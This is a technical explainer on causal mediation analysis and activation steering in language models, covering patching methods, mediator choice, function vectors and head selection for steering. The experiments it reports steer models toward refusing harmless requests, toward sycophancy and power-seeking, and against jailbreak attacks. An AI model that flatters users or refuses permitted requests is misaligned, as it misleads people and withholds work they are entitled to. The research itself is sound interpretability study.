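With a language model, a researcher can run the prose prompt, store the head's output, and then run the verse prompt with the stored value in place. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that researchers can produce the model's output for the same sentence under any intervention, whereas each patient in a trial has only one outcome. Researchers can therefore compute the effects for a given prompt pair exactly, but it remains uncertain whether those effects hold for other prompts.

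### A worked example with two heads

Suppose that the prompt affects the answer only through two heads in the same layer, A and B. Let $a$ be 1 if head A has its verse value and 0 if it has its prose value, and define $b$ likewise for head B. The log-odds of a verse answer are

$$Y = -4 + 5a + 2b + ab$$

| Head A | Head B | Log-odds of verse | Probability of verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| prose | prose | −4 | 1.8% |
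| verse | prose | 1 | 73.1% |
| prose | verse | −2 | 11.9% |
| verse | verse | 4 | 98.2% |

The first and last rows are the ordinary runs on the prose and verse prompts, so the total effect is 8. Patching A's verse value into the prose run raises the log-odds by 5, and patching B's raises them by 2. These indirect effects sum to 7, and the remaining 1 comes from the term $ab$, which contributes only when both heads have their verse values.

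A researcher can also start from the verse run and replace verse values with prose values, one at a time. Giving A its prose value lowers the log-odds by 6, from 4 to −2, and giving B its prose value lowers them by 3. The sum is now 9 because each replacement also removes the interaction, so the sum counts it twice.

The natural direct effect with A as the mediator is 2, since the verse prompt with A held at its prose value gives −2 instead of −4. Adding the indirect effect of 5 gives 7, again 1 short. Adding the removal cost of 6 gives exactly 8, and Pearl proves that this always works:

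$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathrm{NDE} + \left[\,Y(x') - Y(x', Z(x))\,\right]$$

According to Vansteelandt's *Mediation analysis*, Robins and Greenland call the bracketed term the total indirect effect. In a linear model, insertion and removal give the same number.

With stronger interactions, the two procedures can give opposite answers. If verse requires both heads, as in $Y = -4 + 8ab$, inserting either one into the prose run has no effect, but removing either one from the verse run lowers $Y$ by the full 8. The same is true of Pearl's patient if aspirin alone does nothing. If either head is enough, as in $Y = -4 + 8a + 8b - 8ab$, inserting either one raises $Y$ by the full 8, and removing either one has no effect. Insertion therefore tests whether a component can produce verse on its own, while removal tests whether the verse answer depends on it.

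Indirect effects can also overlap because components lie on the same path. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) note in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of this kind of research, that everything in the model has to pass through each full layer. Replacing a whole layer's output at every token with its values from the verse run therefore has the same effect as changing the prompt. In a model with 32 layers and a total effect of 8, every layer has an indirect effect of 8, so the indirect effects sum to 256. An indirect effect of 8 doesn't show that a layer produces the total effect by itself.

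### Gender bias in GPT-2, and the tracing of facts

Vig and colleagues were the first to use mediation analysis on language models. They studied gender bias in five sizes of GPT-2, with prompts such as "The nurse said that". They measured the probability of "he" divided by that of "she", or the reverse for stereotypically male professions. With "nurse" in the prompt, "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The paper defines effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 = 92.6.

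The dataset combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. The average total effect in GPT-2 Small was 112, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training. The effect averaged 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones.

The mediators in this experiment were individual neurons, each a single number in the activation at the profession word. To test attention heads, the researchers used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where "was caring" fits the nurse and "was screaming" fits the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and patched the attention weights, which determine how much information the pronoun's position draws from each earlier word.

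A few components accounted for most of the effect. In GPT-2 Small, patching ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them, and the first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. Patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all of them, and more than half of these neurons were in the word embeddings and the first layer. The heads acted almost independently, with the sum of their separate effects within 12% of their joint effect in every model. The direct and indirect effects also nearly added up to the total effect.

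The neurons, by contrast, had separate effects that summed to 4.0 in GPT-2 Small, while patching them together gave an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce one another, but the proportional scale could explain part of this gap. If ten neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.6, each has an effect of 0.6 and the sum is 6, but together they multiply the ratio by 110, an effect of 109. On a logarithmic scale, their effects would add exactly. Vig and colleagues report that their results held under several other measures, including one that uses logarithms of probability ratios.

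A few important heads also stood out in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict text from left to right. This pattern was less consistent in models trained to fill in missing words. In the large version of BERT, a few heads stood out under one way of scoring the candidate answers but not another.

In 2022 Meng and colleagues used a related method, causal tracing, to find where models store facts. They changed the activations by adding random noise at three times the usual standard deviation, instead of taking them from a second prompt. This method needs no matched prompt, but a component found this way may matter for reasons unrelated to any particular contrast. Meng and colleagues later edited facts in the model's weights, although Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the traced locations weren't always the best ones to edit.

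### Estimating effects for many components at once

Activation patching computes the indirect effect exactly. With $a$ for a component's activation on the prose prompt, $a + \delta$ for its activation on the verse prompt, and $M$ for the output measure, it gives

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

Each component needs its own run of the model. Llama 2 7B has 32 × 32 = 1,024 heads, so scoring all of them on 100 prompt pairs takes 102,400 patched runs.

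Attribution patching replaces these runs with a linear estimate based on the gradient, which is the slope of $M$ with respect to each number in the activation:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \delta \cdot \nabla_a M(a)$$

According to *SAGE* (2024), the method needs only three passes through the model for each prompt pair, even when scoring every connection in the network. Two forward passes record both sets of activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component. Using 100 prompt pairs therefore takes 300 passes.

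The estimate is exact when $M$ changes linearly as the activation moves from its prose value to its verse value. If $a$ and $b$ in the two-head example can take any value between 0 and 1, the slopes at the prose prompt are 5 and 2, the same as the patching effects. Suppose the researcher instead measures the probability of verse rather than the log-odds. Patching head A raises the probability from 0.018 to 0.731, an increase of 0.713. Attribution patching predicts an increase of only 0.088, because the probability curve is almost flat at 0.018.

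The estimate can also be too high. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the two scores for connections in a model. The correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and attribution patching estimated effects at about twice their true size. For the most extreme connection, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the full effect. In the paper's tests, attribution patching was still better at finding circuits than the slower patching method. A rough score can be good enough for choosing which components to keep, even if it poorly estimates how much each contributes.

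Missing a component is a more serious problem when researchers use attribution patching to narrow the search, because they may never test that component again. Kramár and colleagues describe two causes in *AtP* (2024). The first involves attention heads, which set their attention weights by comparing a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens. If nearly all the weight is on one token, a small change in the query has hardly any effect, so the gradient is close to zero even when replacing the whole query can move the attention to another token. Their correction computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after that.

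Cancellation is the other reason the standard method misses components. A component may raise the output by one route and lower it by another, so a small error on either route is large compared with the total. In one missed neuron, the effect that reached the output without passing through later components was 12.2 times the total effect, so the other routes must have cancelled more than nine-tenths of it. GradDrop recomputes the estimate with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time and combines the results. This recovers neurons that the standard method misses, but requires a backward pass for every layer. Most of the overall improvement came from the attention correction.

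*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes adding the next term of the Taylor series:

$$\Delta \approx \delta \cdot \nabla_a M(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$, which describe how the slope changes. The correction requires only the product of $H$ with $\delta$, not the whole matrix. According to the paper, this term accounts for most of the error, but whether it does depends on how far the patch moves the activation. In the probability example, the correction raises the estimate from 0.088 to 0.301, still less than half of the true 0.713.

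Integrated gradients avoid relying on the slope at one point. The method averages the slopes along the way from the prose value to the verse value:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{IG}} = \delta \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_a M(a + \lambda\delta)\, d\lambda$$

If only one component changes, the integral equals its patching effect. Researchers approximate the integral with a few points. Five evenly spaced points give 0.718 for head A, close to 0.713. But running five forward and backward passes for each head takes longer than patching the head once, so the method saves time only if many components change together and the same passes are used for all of them.

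Moving them together changes what the score means. In the log-odds example, if $a$ and $b$ rise from 0 to 1 at the same rate, the average slopes give scores of 5.5 for A and 2.5 for B. These sum to the total effect of 8, with the interaction split equally between the heads. They differ from both the insertion effects of 5 and 2 and the removal effects of 6 and 3.

Knockouts don't use a second prompt at all. They overwrite the activation with zero or with its average over many inputs:

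$$\Delta_{\text{zero}} = M(0) - M(a) \qquad \Delta_{\text{mean}} = M(\bar{a}) - M(a)$$

Suppose head A outputs a single number, 3 on the prose prompt and 8 on the verse prompt, and each unit adds 1 to the log-odds of verse in the prose run. Patching in the verse output adds 5. If half of the inputs are verse, the head's average output is 5.5, so a mean knockout, which substitutes that average, adds 2.5. A zero knockout subtracts 3, so a head that raises the log-odds of verse when patched appears important for a prose run.

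Zero has no special meaning for most activations, and later layers may never have received such a value in training. Mueller and colleagues therefore consider the mean more principled. A resampling knockout uses the activation from a randomly chosen input, which is at least a value the model produces. All three knockouts find components that matter for any reason, including reasons the two prompts share. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Knocking it out could make a model worse at choosing between "is" and "are" after "dog", though the neuron has nothing to do with grammar in general. Patching between "The key" and "The keys" would not identify that neuron, but it would also miss any part of the grammar that works the same way for both prompts.

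### Choosing the mediator

Every estimator above requires choosing what counts as a component. Mueller and colleagues compare types of mediator by how few parts an explanation needs, how widely it applies, how little else it affects and how closely it matches the model's own computation. No type is best on all four. The counts below are for Llama 2 7B.

| Mediator | Number | Main advantage | Main drawback |
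|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 32 | Quick to search | Combines all the information at that depth |
| Attention head | 1,024 | Shows how information moves between tokens | Usually has several functions |
| Neuron (one number in the residual stream after a layer) | 131,072 | Smallest ready-made part | Often responds to unrelated things |
| Direction | Unlimited | Can correspond to a single concept | Researchers must first find it |
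| Sparse autoencoder feature | Set by the dictionary | Needs no labelled examples | Reproduces the activation imperfectly |

Patching a full layer is most useful when the researcher patches one token at a time. Patching at "prose" and then at the question mark can show how far the information about style has moved by that layer, but not which of the 4,096 numbers carry it.

Heads and neurons are already part of the model, so researchers can search them exhaustively without any training. However, a head or neuron rarely has just one function. A single neuron may respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, and a head can carry both the style and the subject of an answer. When a researcher changes one head, other heads may compensate, which makes the changed head's contribution look smaller than it was.

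A direction can separate the style from the subject. With $u$ a direction of length 1, a researcher patches only the component along $u$:

$$h' = h + \left[(h_{\text{verse}} - h) \cdot u\right] u$$

If $h = (1, 6)$, $h_{\text{verse}} = (5, 9)$ and $u = (1, 0)$, the result is $(5, 6)$. The first number changes to its verse value and the second stays the same. Using a steering vector as $u$ tests whether the model's own verse answer depends on that direction. The same test can also check a direction from a linear probe.

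The drawback is that researchers have to choose $u$ from an unlimited number of directions, so they can't search them all. Training to find $u$ can also introduce a concept that the model doesn't use. Sparse autoencoders reduce the choice to a finite list of features, which researchers can search like neurons and which are usually easier to interpret. However, Mueller and colleagues estimate that training them takes more than a day on one A100 processor, even for a model with under 1 billion parameters. The features may also leave out part of what the model computes.

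The best choice of mediator depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues recommend starting with fine-grained features, such as those from sparse autoencoders, when a researcher wants to explain a behaviour but has no prior hypothesis. They recommend learned subspaces, which are sets of several directions, when the researcher has a hypothesis about how the model works. They think layers, heads or neurons may be enough for locating a behaviour in order to edit or steer it, since the researcher doesn't need to understand everything the component does. They also cite evidence that finer mediators can give better control. In one study, removing sparse autoencoder features reduced bias more effectively than removing neurons. Another study found that directions from labelled examples, including difference-in-means, worked much better than sparse autoencoder features.

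Testing components one at a time may still be inadequate when they interact. If verse needs both heads, only patching them together will reveal that. Llama 2 7B has 523,776 pairs of heads, each of which would need its own run, and the number of possible sets doubles with every additional head. Vig and colleagues therefore added one head at a time, always choosing the one that most increased the joint effect. This search can miss a pair of heads that have an effect only together. Other researchers train a mask that switches components on or off, adjusting the whole set at once. This makes larger sets practical but doesn't guarantee finding the best one.

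## Using mediation scores to choose where to steer

Researchers can use indirect effects to choose where in a model to apply a steering vector. They patch each attention head in turn, rank the heads by their effect on the answer, and steer only those at the top. Other ways of choosing, such as picking heads at random, take less compute, so the scores help with steering only if they give better results than these simpler methods.

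### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used mediation scores to build vectors for tasks that a model infers from examples. The prompt "hot: cold, big: small, fast:" leads a model to answer "slow", although nothing in the prompt mentions antonyms. Some attention heads must carry information about the task from the examples to the last token, so Todd and colleagues looked for those heads at the last token.

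*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) sets out the procedure in formulas. Let $a_j(p)$ be the output of head $j$ on prompt $p$. The researcher first averages it over a set $P_t$ of prompts for task $t$ that the model answers correctly:

$$\bar{a}_j^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_j(p)$$

The next step is to shuffle the answers in the examples ("hot: small, big: cold, fast:"), so that the prompt no longer reveals the task. On such a prompt $\tilde{p}$, the head's causal indirect effect is the gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$ when the head takes its average value from the intact prompts:

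$$\mathrm{CIE}_j(\tilde{p}) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\, a_j := \bar{a}_j^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

If "slow" has a probability of 4% after the shuffled prompt and 19% after the replacement, the head scores 0.15. Averaging over prompts and tasks gives the average indirect effect, by which Todd and colleagues ranked the heads. With $A$ for the set of top heads, the function vector is the sum of their average outputs:

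$$v_t = \sum_{j \in A} \bar{a}_j^{\,t}$$

They add this vector to the residual stream of a new prompt, at one layer and only at the last token. Summing the chosen heads' outputs makes sense because each head adds its output to the stream. The vector is therefore roughly what those heads would have contributed if the new prompt had contained examples.

Adding a function vector built from a small number of attention heads was enough to make models perform the task on prompts without examples and in ordinary running text. The effects were strong in the middle layers. The vectors often contained information about which words could be answers, but that information alone was not enough to rebuild a working vector. Adding function vectors together produced, to some extent, vectors for new, more complex tasks.

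The method doesn't transfer to every model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) used it on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, scoring heads separately for each task and selecting 16 to 80 of them depending on model size. Function vectors did not make any Gemma 3 model perform a task without examples. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads without patching, by how far their output on a task departs from the average behaviour its method predicts. This takes one forward pass per prompt and needs no contrasting prompts.

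### Scoring a head by its effect on a whole response

A function vector's score depends on the probability of one correct word. A poem has no single correct word, so generative causal mediation (GCM), a method from Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, scores heads by the log-probability of two complete responses.

1. The researcher writes pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible, and the model answers both. In the verse example, prompt $x$ leads to a prose response $r$, and prompt $x'$ leads to a verse response $r'$.
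2. The model runs on the prose prompt with one head's output replaced by its output on the verse prompt. The researcher records the log-probability of each response in this patched run.
3. The head's score is the log-probability of the verse response minus that of the prose response, averaged over all pairs.
4. The researcher ranks the heads and steers the top $k$ percent. Each head gets its own vector, and all share the same strength $\alpha$.

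With $z_j$ for the output of head $j$, the score is

$$S_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log p\big(r_i' \mid x_i,\, z_j := z_j(x_i')\big) - \log p\big(r_i \mid x_i,\, z_j := z_j(x_i')\big)\right]$$

All responses are 128 tokens long, so differences in length don't affect the comparison.

An indirect effect is a change from an unpatched run, but the formula in the paper contains only the patched run. The missing term is

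$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log p(r_i' \mid x_i) - \log p(r_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

$B$ doesn't depend on the head, so subtracting it shifts every score on a given set of prompts by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, if $B$ is −60 and three heads score −52, −58 and −61, their indirect effects are 8, 2 and −1, in the same order. However, the raw scores alone don't show that the third head pushes away from verse, and researchers can't compare them between prompt sets with different values of $B$. Ranking the raw scores by absolute size would wrongly put −61 first.

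The Taylor expansion behind attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the verse activation minus the prose activation, but the formula in the February 2026 version of the paper has the opposite sign. For a head whose output is 2 on the prose prompt and 5 on the verse prompt, with a gradient of 3, the expansion gives +9 and the paper's formula gives −9. With the paper's formula, choosing the highest scores would select the heads that most favour prose. In the experiments, attribution patching chose heads about as well as activation patching did, so the mistake is probably in the text and not in the code.

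Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also tested knockouts, which set each head to zero, and compared the three mediation scores with two baselines. One baseline picks heads at random, and the other uses inference-time intervention (ITI), a steering method that Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. ITI trains a linear probe on each head's activations and steers the heads whose probes best separate the two classes. Comparing ITI with patching contrasts heads whose activations reveal the style with heads that change the style of the answer.

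### What the experiments found

The tests covered three chat models (Qwen1.5 14B, OLMo 13B and SOLAR 10.7B) and three tasks with 50 prompt pairs each. For refusal, the team wrote pairs of requests that differ in one token, so that the model answers one and refuses the other. Steering was meant to make it refuse the harmless request. For sycophancy, the user says "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku" and then asks for a critique, and steering should make the model critical of a poem the user loves. The verse task used questions from GPT-4o with an instruction to respond in prose or in verse.

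The team steered the chosen heads by adding a difference-in-means vector, by replacing each head's activations with a scaled average of its activations on the contrasting prompts ("mean steering"), or by applying ReFT, the trained edit described earlier. For each combination they tried ten strengths and twelve shares of heads: each whole percentage from 1% to 10%, 50%, and 100%.

Llama 3.1 70B judged the results. A response counted as a success only if it received the top mark for the target behaviour, for relevance and for fluency. The judge's marks matched a single human annotator's on 82% to 95% of about 200 examples per criterion. Two of the criteria are weaker than their names suggest, because a steered answer only had to express more hesitation than the original to count as "refusal", and only had to point out more flaws or suggest more improvements to count as less sycophantic.

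The table shows average success in the February 2026 version of the paper, which was revised in April. The first three columns of numbers are averages of the reported results over the nine combinations of model and task.

| Heads chosen by | Difference-in-means | Mean steering | ReFT | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
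| Probes (ITI) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Random choice | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Knockouts | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Patching clearly beats probes only when the researcher steers by adding a difference-in-means vector. With mean steering and ReFT, its lead is 0.01 to 0.03. Knockouts come last overall but beat probes under difference-in-means steering, so the best way to choose heads depends on the steering method. *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, a 2025 workshop abstract by the same group, reported that all its variants consistently beat the baselines. The larger study doesn't support that claim for knockouts.

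Probes beat both patching methods in 5 of the 27 combinations of model, task and steering method. The largest gap was for verse in Qwen with mean steering, where probes averaged 0.45 and the patching methods 0.20 and 0.18. Probes also scored higher with mean steering in SOLAR, for both verse (0.33 against 0.13 and 0.10) and sycophancy (0.61 against 0.46 and 0.44). The other two cases were refusal in OLMo with difference-in-means (0.58 against 0.55 for both patching methods) and with ReFT (0.31 against 0.24 for both).

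Sankaranarayanan and colleagues summarise the comparison differently, by counting how often at least one of the three mediation scores significantly beat a baseline. This happened in 94% of comparisons with difference-in-means, 78% with mean steering and 44% with ReFT. The count favours GCM because only one of its three scores has to beat the baseline. Their overall significance test also treats 3,240 settings as independent observations, although many share the same 50 prompts and many of the same heads, so the extremely small p-values overstate the certainty.

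### Wide working range or better result

Each average covers all 120 combinations of strength and share, including many that a user would never choose. A selection method can get a high average by working tolerably at many settings, even if its best setting is no better than another method's. Someone who wants to control a model would tune the settings and use the best one.

The best results look quite different from the averages. The next table shows the highest success rates in Qwen with difference-in-means when steering at most 5% and at most 10% of heads.

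| Heads chosen by | Refusal, up to 5% | Refusal, up to 10% | Verse, up to 5% | Verse, up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Attribution patching | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Knockouts | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Probes (ITI) | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Random choice | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

When at most 5% of heads are steered, heads chosen by activation patching work far better than random ones, especially for verse. Random heads match or beat them on both tasks when up to 10% can be steered. On the sycophancy task, steering a random 3% of heads was enough for a 100% success rate. Mediation scores are therefore useful for finding small sets of heads that work, but they offer little advantage over random choice when a researcher is willing to steer 10% of heads.

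Each of these maxima is the best of 50 or 100 settings on the same 50 prompts, so it is likely to be too high. The random sets also gave erratic results. At $\alpha = 10$, verse success was 0.20 with 3% of heads, zero with 4% and 5%, 0.98 with 6% and 0.38 with 7%. A fair estimate of how well steering with random heads works would average over many draws.

Steering every head requires no selection, and at $\alpha = 1$ it succeeded on 94% of refusal prompts in Qwen, 100% of sycophancy prompts and 94% of verse prompts. However, it works only over a narrow range of strengths. Doubling the strength reduced refusal success to 6%, while verse success stayed high at $\alpha = 2$ and fell sharply by $\alpha = 5$. A grid that extends to $\alpha = 10$ mostly tests all-head steering at strengths that break the text.

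When the team counted refusals by looking for typical phrases, steering all the heads in Qwen scored 100% at every strength, but the strict judge accepted none of the responses at $\alpha = 10$.

The same $\alpha$ also changes some sets of heads more than others. A head whose activation differs more between the two prompts gets a longer difference-in-means vector, and it will often have a larger indirect effect for the same reason. At the same $\alpha$, steering may therefore change the heads selected by patching more in total than it changes random heads. Part of patching's advantage at low strengths could come from this larger change rather than from a better choice of heads. The team tried giving the difference-in-means vectors equal length but kept the original lengths because steering worked better with them. They did normalise ReFT's vectors, and the choice of heads mattered less with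 ReFT. They attribute this to ReFT's training, which can compensate for a poor choice of heads, but the more equal vector lengths might also contribute.

### Whether localisation helps control

The usual reason for steering only a few heads is to leave the rest of the model undisturbed. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Accuracy fell as steering strength and the share of steered heads increased, but the variants that found the smallest sets of relevant heads tended to reduce accuracy the most. Steering all heads at $\alpha = 1$ achieved high steering success with very little loss of accuracy. This may be because a few heads need a much larger $\alpha$ than all the heads together, and a large change in a few places can do more harm than a small change everywhere. However, steering all heads sometimes made answers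 less fluent or less relevant.

Success also fell on new prompts. The team took the best mediation method for each model and task, kept the vectors from the original prompts, and tested them on other datasets for the same behaviours. The best settings had mostly reached 90% or more on the original prompts, but success on the new ones was 10–30% for sycophancy, 40–80% for refusal, and 20–80% for verse. Sycophancy had been the easiest task to steer on the original haiku prompts but transferred worst, so the vector may have captured something about "love" and "hate" in that template and little about flattery in general. All-head steering was a workable alternative on the new prompts too, though results varied by model and task.

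These results bear on the older dispute over editing facts, in which Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing did not predict where an edit would work best. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues describe their findings as stronger evidence for localisation, because their scores beat the baselines when they steered few heads. But in the appendix they conclude that causal localisation may not be necessary for control, and cite Hase and colleagues in support.

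The two studies are compatible. Hase and colleagues asked whether the location with the largest score is the best place to edit the weights permanently, while GCM is used to choose a few heads to alter during a run. A fact or style can pass through one location and still be altered by a change elsewhere, because later layers read the sum of everything in the residual stream. The evidence for GCM supports using indirect effects to choose heads when a researcher can steer only a few. It doesn't show that steering a few heads is preferable. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues expect localisation to matter more for harder goals, such as controlling a more specific concept or several concepts at once, but leave these to future work.

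### From single scores to sets of heads

GCM scores heads one at a time and then steers them as a group, which works only if the individual scores help predict the joint effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows how far individual scores can differ from the joint effect. The paper tests GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified a circuit of 26 heads for this task. Knocking out those 26 heads lowered the logit of the right name, relative to the wrong one, by 4.7, while knocking out all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.7.

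Some heads in this circuit are backups, which contribute little until a researcher removes the main heads and then take over. A score that removes one head at a time therefore makes them look unimportant. A score that inserts one head's output at a time can underrate other heads. Duplicate-token heads, which detect that a name has already occurred, have almost no effect when a researcher inserts their output alone, because it matters only if other heads are active too. GCM's activation patching measures the effect of insertion, so it would give a low rank to any head in the verse task that depends on others in this way.

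Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all heads by insertion and by removal on five tasks and compared the rankings. Changing one word between singular and plural gave nearly identical rankings in GPT-2 Small, with a rank correlation of 0.996. Larger differences between the prompts reduced it to about 0.51 on two tasks, and larger GPT-2 models brought it down to 0.15 and 0.10. They also prove a bound on the gap between the two scores of a head:

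$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \lVert \delta_M \rVert \, \lVert \delta_B \rVert \, \max \lVert \nabla^2 \Psi \rVert$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the head, and the last factor measures how sharply the output $\Psi$ curves as the residual stream changes. Prompts that differ in one word help keep the first two factors small. GCM's prompts nominally meet this condition, but a word that turns an essay into a poem can still change many activations by a large amount. Comparing insertion and removal scores for the same heads would show whether that happens, but would require one more set of patched runs.

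### Choosing single numbers without patching

A head of Llama 2 7B outputs 128 numbers, and some of them may help with a task while others hurt. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, therefore select single numbers. Their reasoning starts from the fact that a matrix multiplies each activation, and the result is a weighted sum of the matrix's columns:

$$Wx = \sum_i x_i W_{:,i}$$

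Each number $x_i$ determines how much of one column enters the sum, and each column makes different output tokens more likely. Steering a whole head changes the contribution of all its columns, including those that make the wrong tokens more likely.

They illustrate this with one head in layer 27 of Llama 2 7B Chat and BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Without steering, accuracy was 70.5%. ITI raised it to 71.6%, and the adaptive method of Wang and colleagues raised it to 73.7%. Steering only number 84 raised it to 74.5%, and steering four helpful numbers together raised it further. Adding two harmful numbers to those four lowered accuracy.

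The example shows that numbers within a head have different effects, but it is weak evidence that steering one number is better. Number 84 was the best of the 32 that the team sampled from this head, so its advantage comes partly from the search. On Feng and colleagues' sample question, steering it also raised the probability of "yes" and lowered that of "no". A general push toward "yes" improves accuracy if the model says "no" too often, without helping it understand the question.

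Their method, AUSteer, selects numbers without such a sweep. It needs contrast pairs, each with a good and a bad response, and it counts how often each number is higher for the good one. Write $r_i^{\text{pos}}$ for the share of pairs in which $x_i$ is higher on the good response and $r_i^{\text{neg}}$ for the share in which it is lower. The score is

$$s_i = \max(r_i^{\text{pos}},\, r_i^{\text{neg}})$$

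A number that is higher on the good response in 90 of 100 pairs scores 0.9. Using counts instead of raw differences makes scores comparable between layers, because activations tend to grow with depth. AUSteer then multiplies each selected number by $1 + \alpha r_i^{\text{pos}}$ if it tends to be higher on good responses, and by $1 - \alpha r_i^{\text{neg}}$ if it tends to be lower. Feng and colleagues report that changing at most 100 numbers clearly outperforms methods that change hundreds or thousands, on reasoning, mathematics and open-ended writing.

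The score measures correlation. If every good response were longer, an activation that tracks response length would score 1.0, even if the model didn't use that activation. A difference of 0.001 in every pair counts as much as a difference of 10. The multiplication also moves negative activations the wrong way, as in the adaptive method of Wang and colleagues. If AUSteer steers well despite this, its results show that researchers can choose effective places to steer without measuring mediation.

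### What a learned mask measures

Training can also choose the places. According to *REAL* (2025), LoFiT learns one scaling number per head from preference data and treats the size of that number as a sign of the head's relevance. Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, do something similar for single numbers in the residual stream and describe the result as causal mediation. Their method, CAS-BiPO, learns a direction $v$ together with a mask $m$ that switches each of the 4,096 numbers on or off:

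$$h' = h + \alpha\,(m \odot v)$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. During training the mask can take any value between 0 and 1, and a threshold later makes it binary. The main objective comes from BiPO, an earlier method that uses a preference loss in both directions, so that adding the vector strengthens a behaviour and subtracting it weakens the behaviour. CAS-BiPO adds a penalty on the size of the mask, with a weight that depends on how far the current sparsity $\rho$ is from a target $\tau$:

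$$\lambda = \lambda_0 \exp\big(\gamma(\tau - \rho)\big)$$

If too few numbers are off, the weight rises and pushes more of them toward zero.

The masked vectors steered almost as well as unmasked BiPO. A judge model rated Llama 2 7B's answers for power-seeking on a scale of 1 to 4. At $\alpha = 2$, the unmasked vector scored 2.94 and the masked ones 2.86 to 2.87. For hallucination, the unmasked vector scored 3.84 and the masked ones 3.73 to 3.77, and for wealth-seeking in Mistral 7B they scored 3.98 and 3.96. The masked vectors suppressed wealth-seeking better at $\alpha = -2$, scoring 1.12 to 1.14 against the unmasked vector's 1.40. In a test of defence against harmful requests, masking reduced the attack success rate at $\alpha = 1$ from 82% to 49%, but at $\alpha = 2$ the unmasked vector stopped every attack and the masked ones let about 2% through.

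Doan and colleagues claim that this takes only 10–30% of the numbers, but their own ablation doesn't support that range. For power-seeking, targets of 70%, 80% and 90% zeros produced masks with 66%, 68% and 68% zeros, so about a third of the numbers stayed on whatever the target. For hallucination and harmful requests, the masks had only 55–57% zeros. This may be because the training formula multiplies the sparsity penalty by +1 when the vector points toward the behaviour and by −1 when it points away. The two signs are picked equally often, so on average the penalty for large masks and the reward for them cancel out.

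The main evidence for mediation is that the mask covered 26.7% of the numbers but captured 94.3% of the change in activations that steering caused. This change was measured at layer 16, one layer after the intervention, and it is a change in activations, not behaviour. Layer 16 adds its output to the stream it receives, so the steering vector is still present in the positions the mask selected, and any mask would show some concentration of this kind. The 94.3% figure is also doubtful, because the reported average change was 0.0381 inside the mask and 0.0174 over all numbers, which would put about 58% of the total absolute change inside the mask.

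The causal argument has a similar gap. Doan and colleagues draw a graph in which the prompt affects the output only through the residual stream at one layer, so the whole stream carries the entire effect and the direct effect is zero. They then use "direct effect" to mean unwanted changes to numbers that don't carry the behaviour, which is not the quantity Pearl defined. Training never compares the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, so it gives the mask no information about which numbers carry the difference between them.

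What the mask does establish is that a trained push on about a third of the numbers is nearly as effective as a push on all of them. Many other thirds might do equally well, and the steering experiments include no random mask of the same size with a vector trained for it. To test for mediation, a researcher would take the values from the model's own runs and copy only the masked ones:

$$h' = h + m \odot (h_{\text{verse}} - h)$$

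If this turns the prose answer into verse, the masked numbers carry the style in the model's normal computation. If only the trained vector has that effect, the mask marks a place where steering can push the model into verse, but the model may never use that place when someone asks for a poem.

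## How the effect of an added vector travels through the model

An added vector can change the text by altering what later attention heads and MLPs compute, or by reaching the unembedding matrix and shifting the logits directly. Causal mediation analysis can estimate how much of the effect goes through each route. The analysis compares a run with the vector to a run without it on the same prompt.

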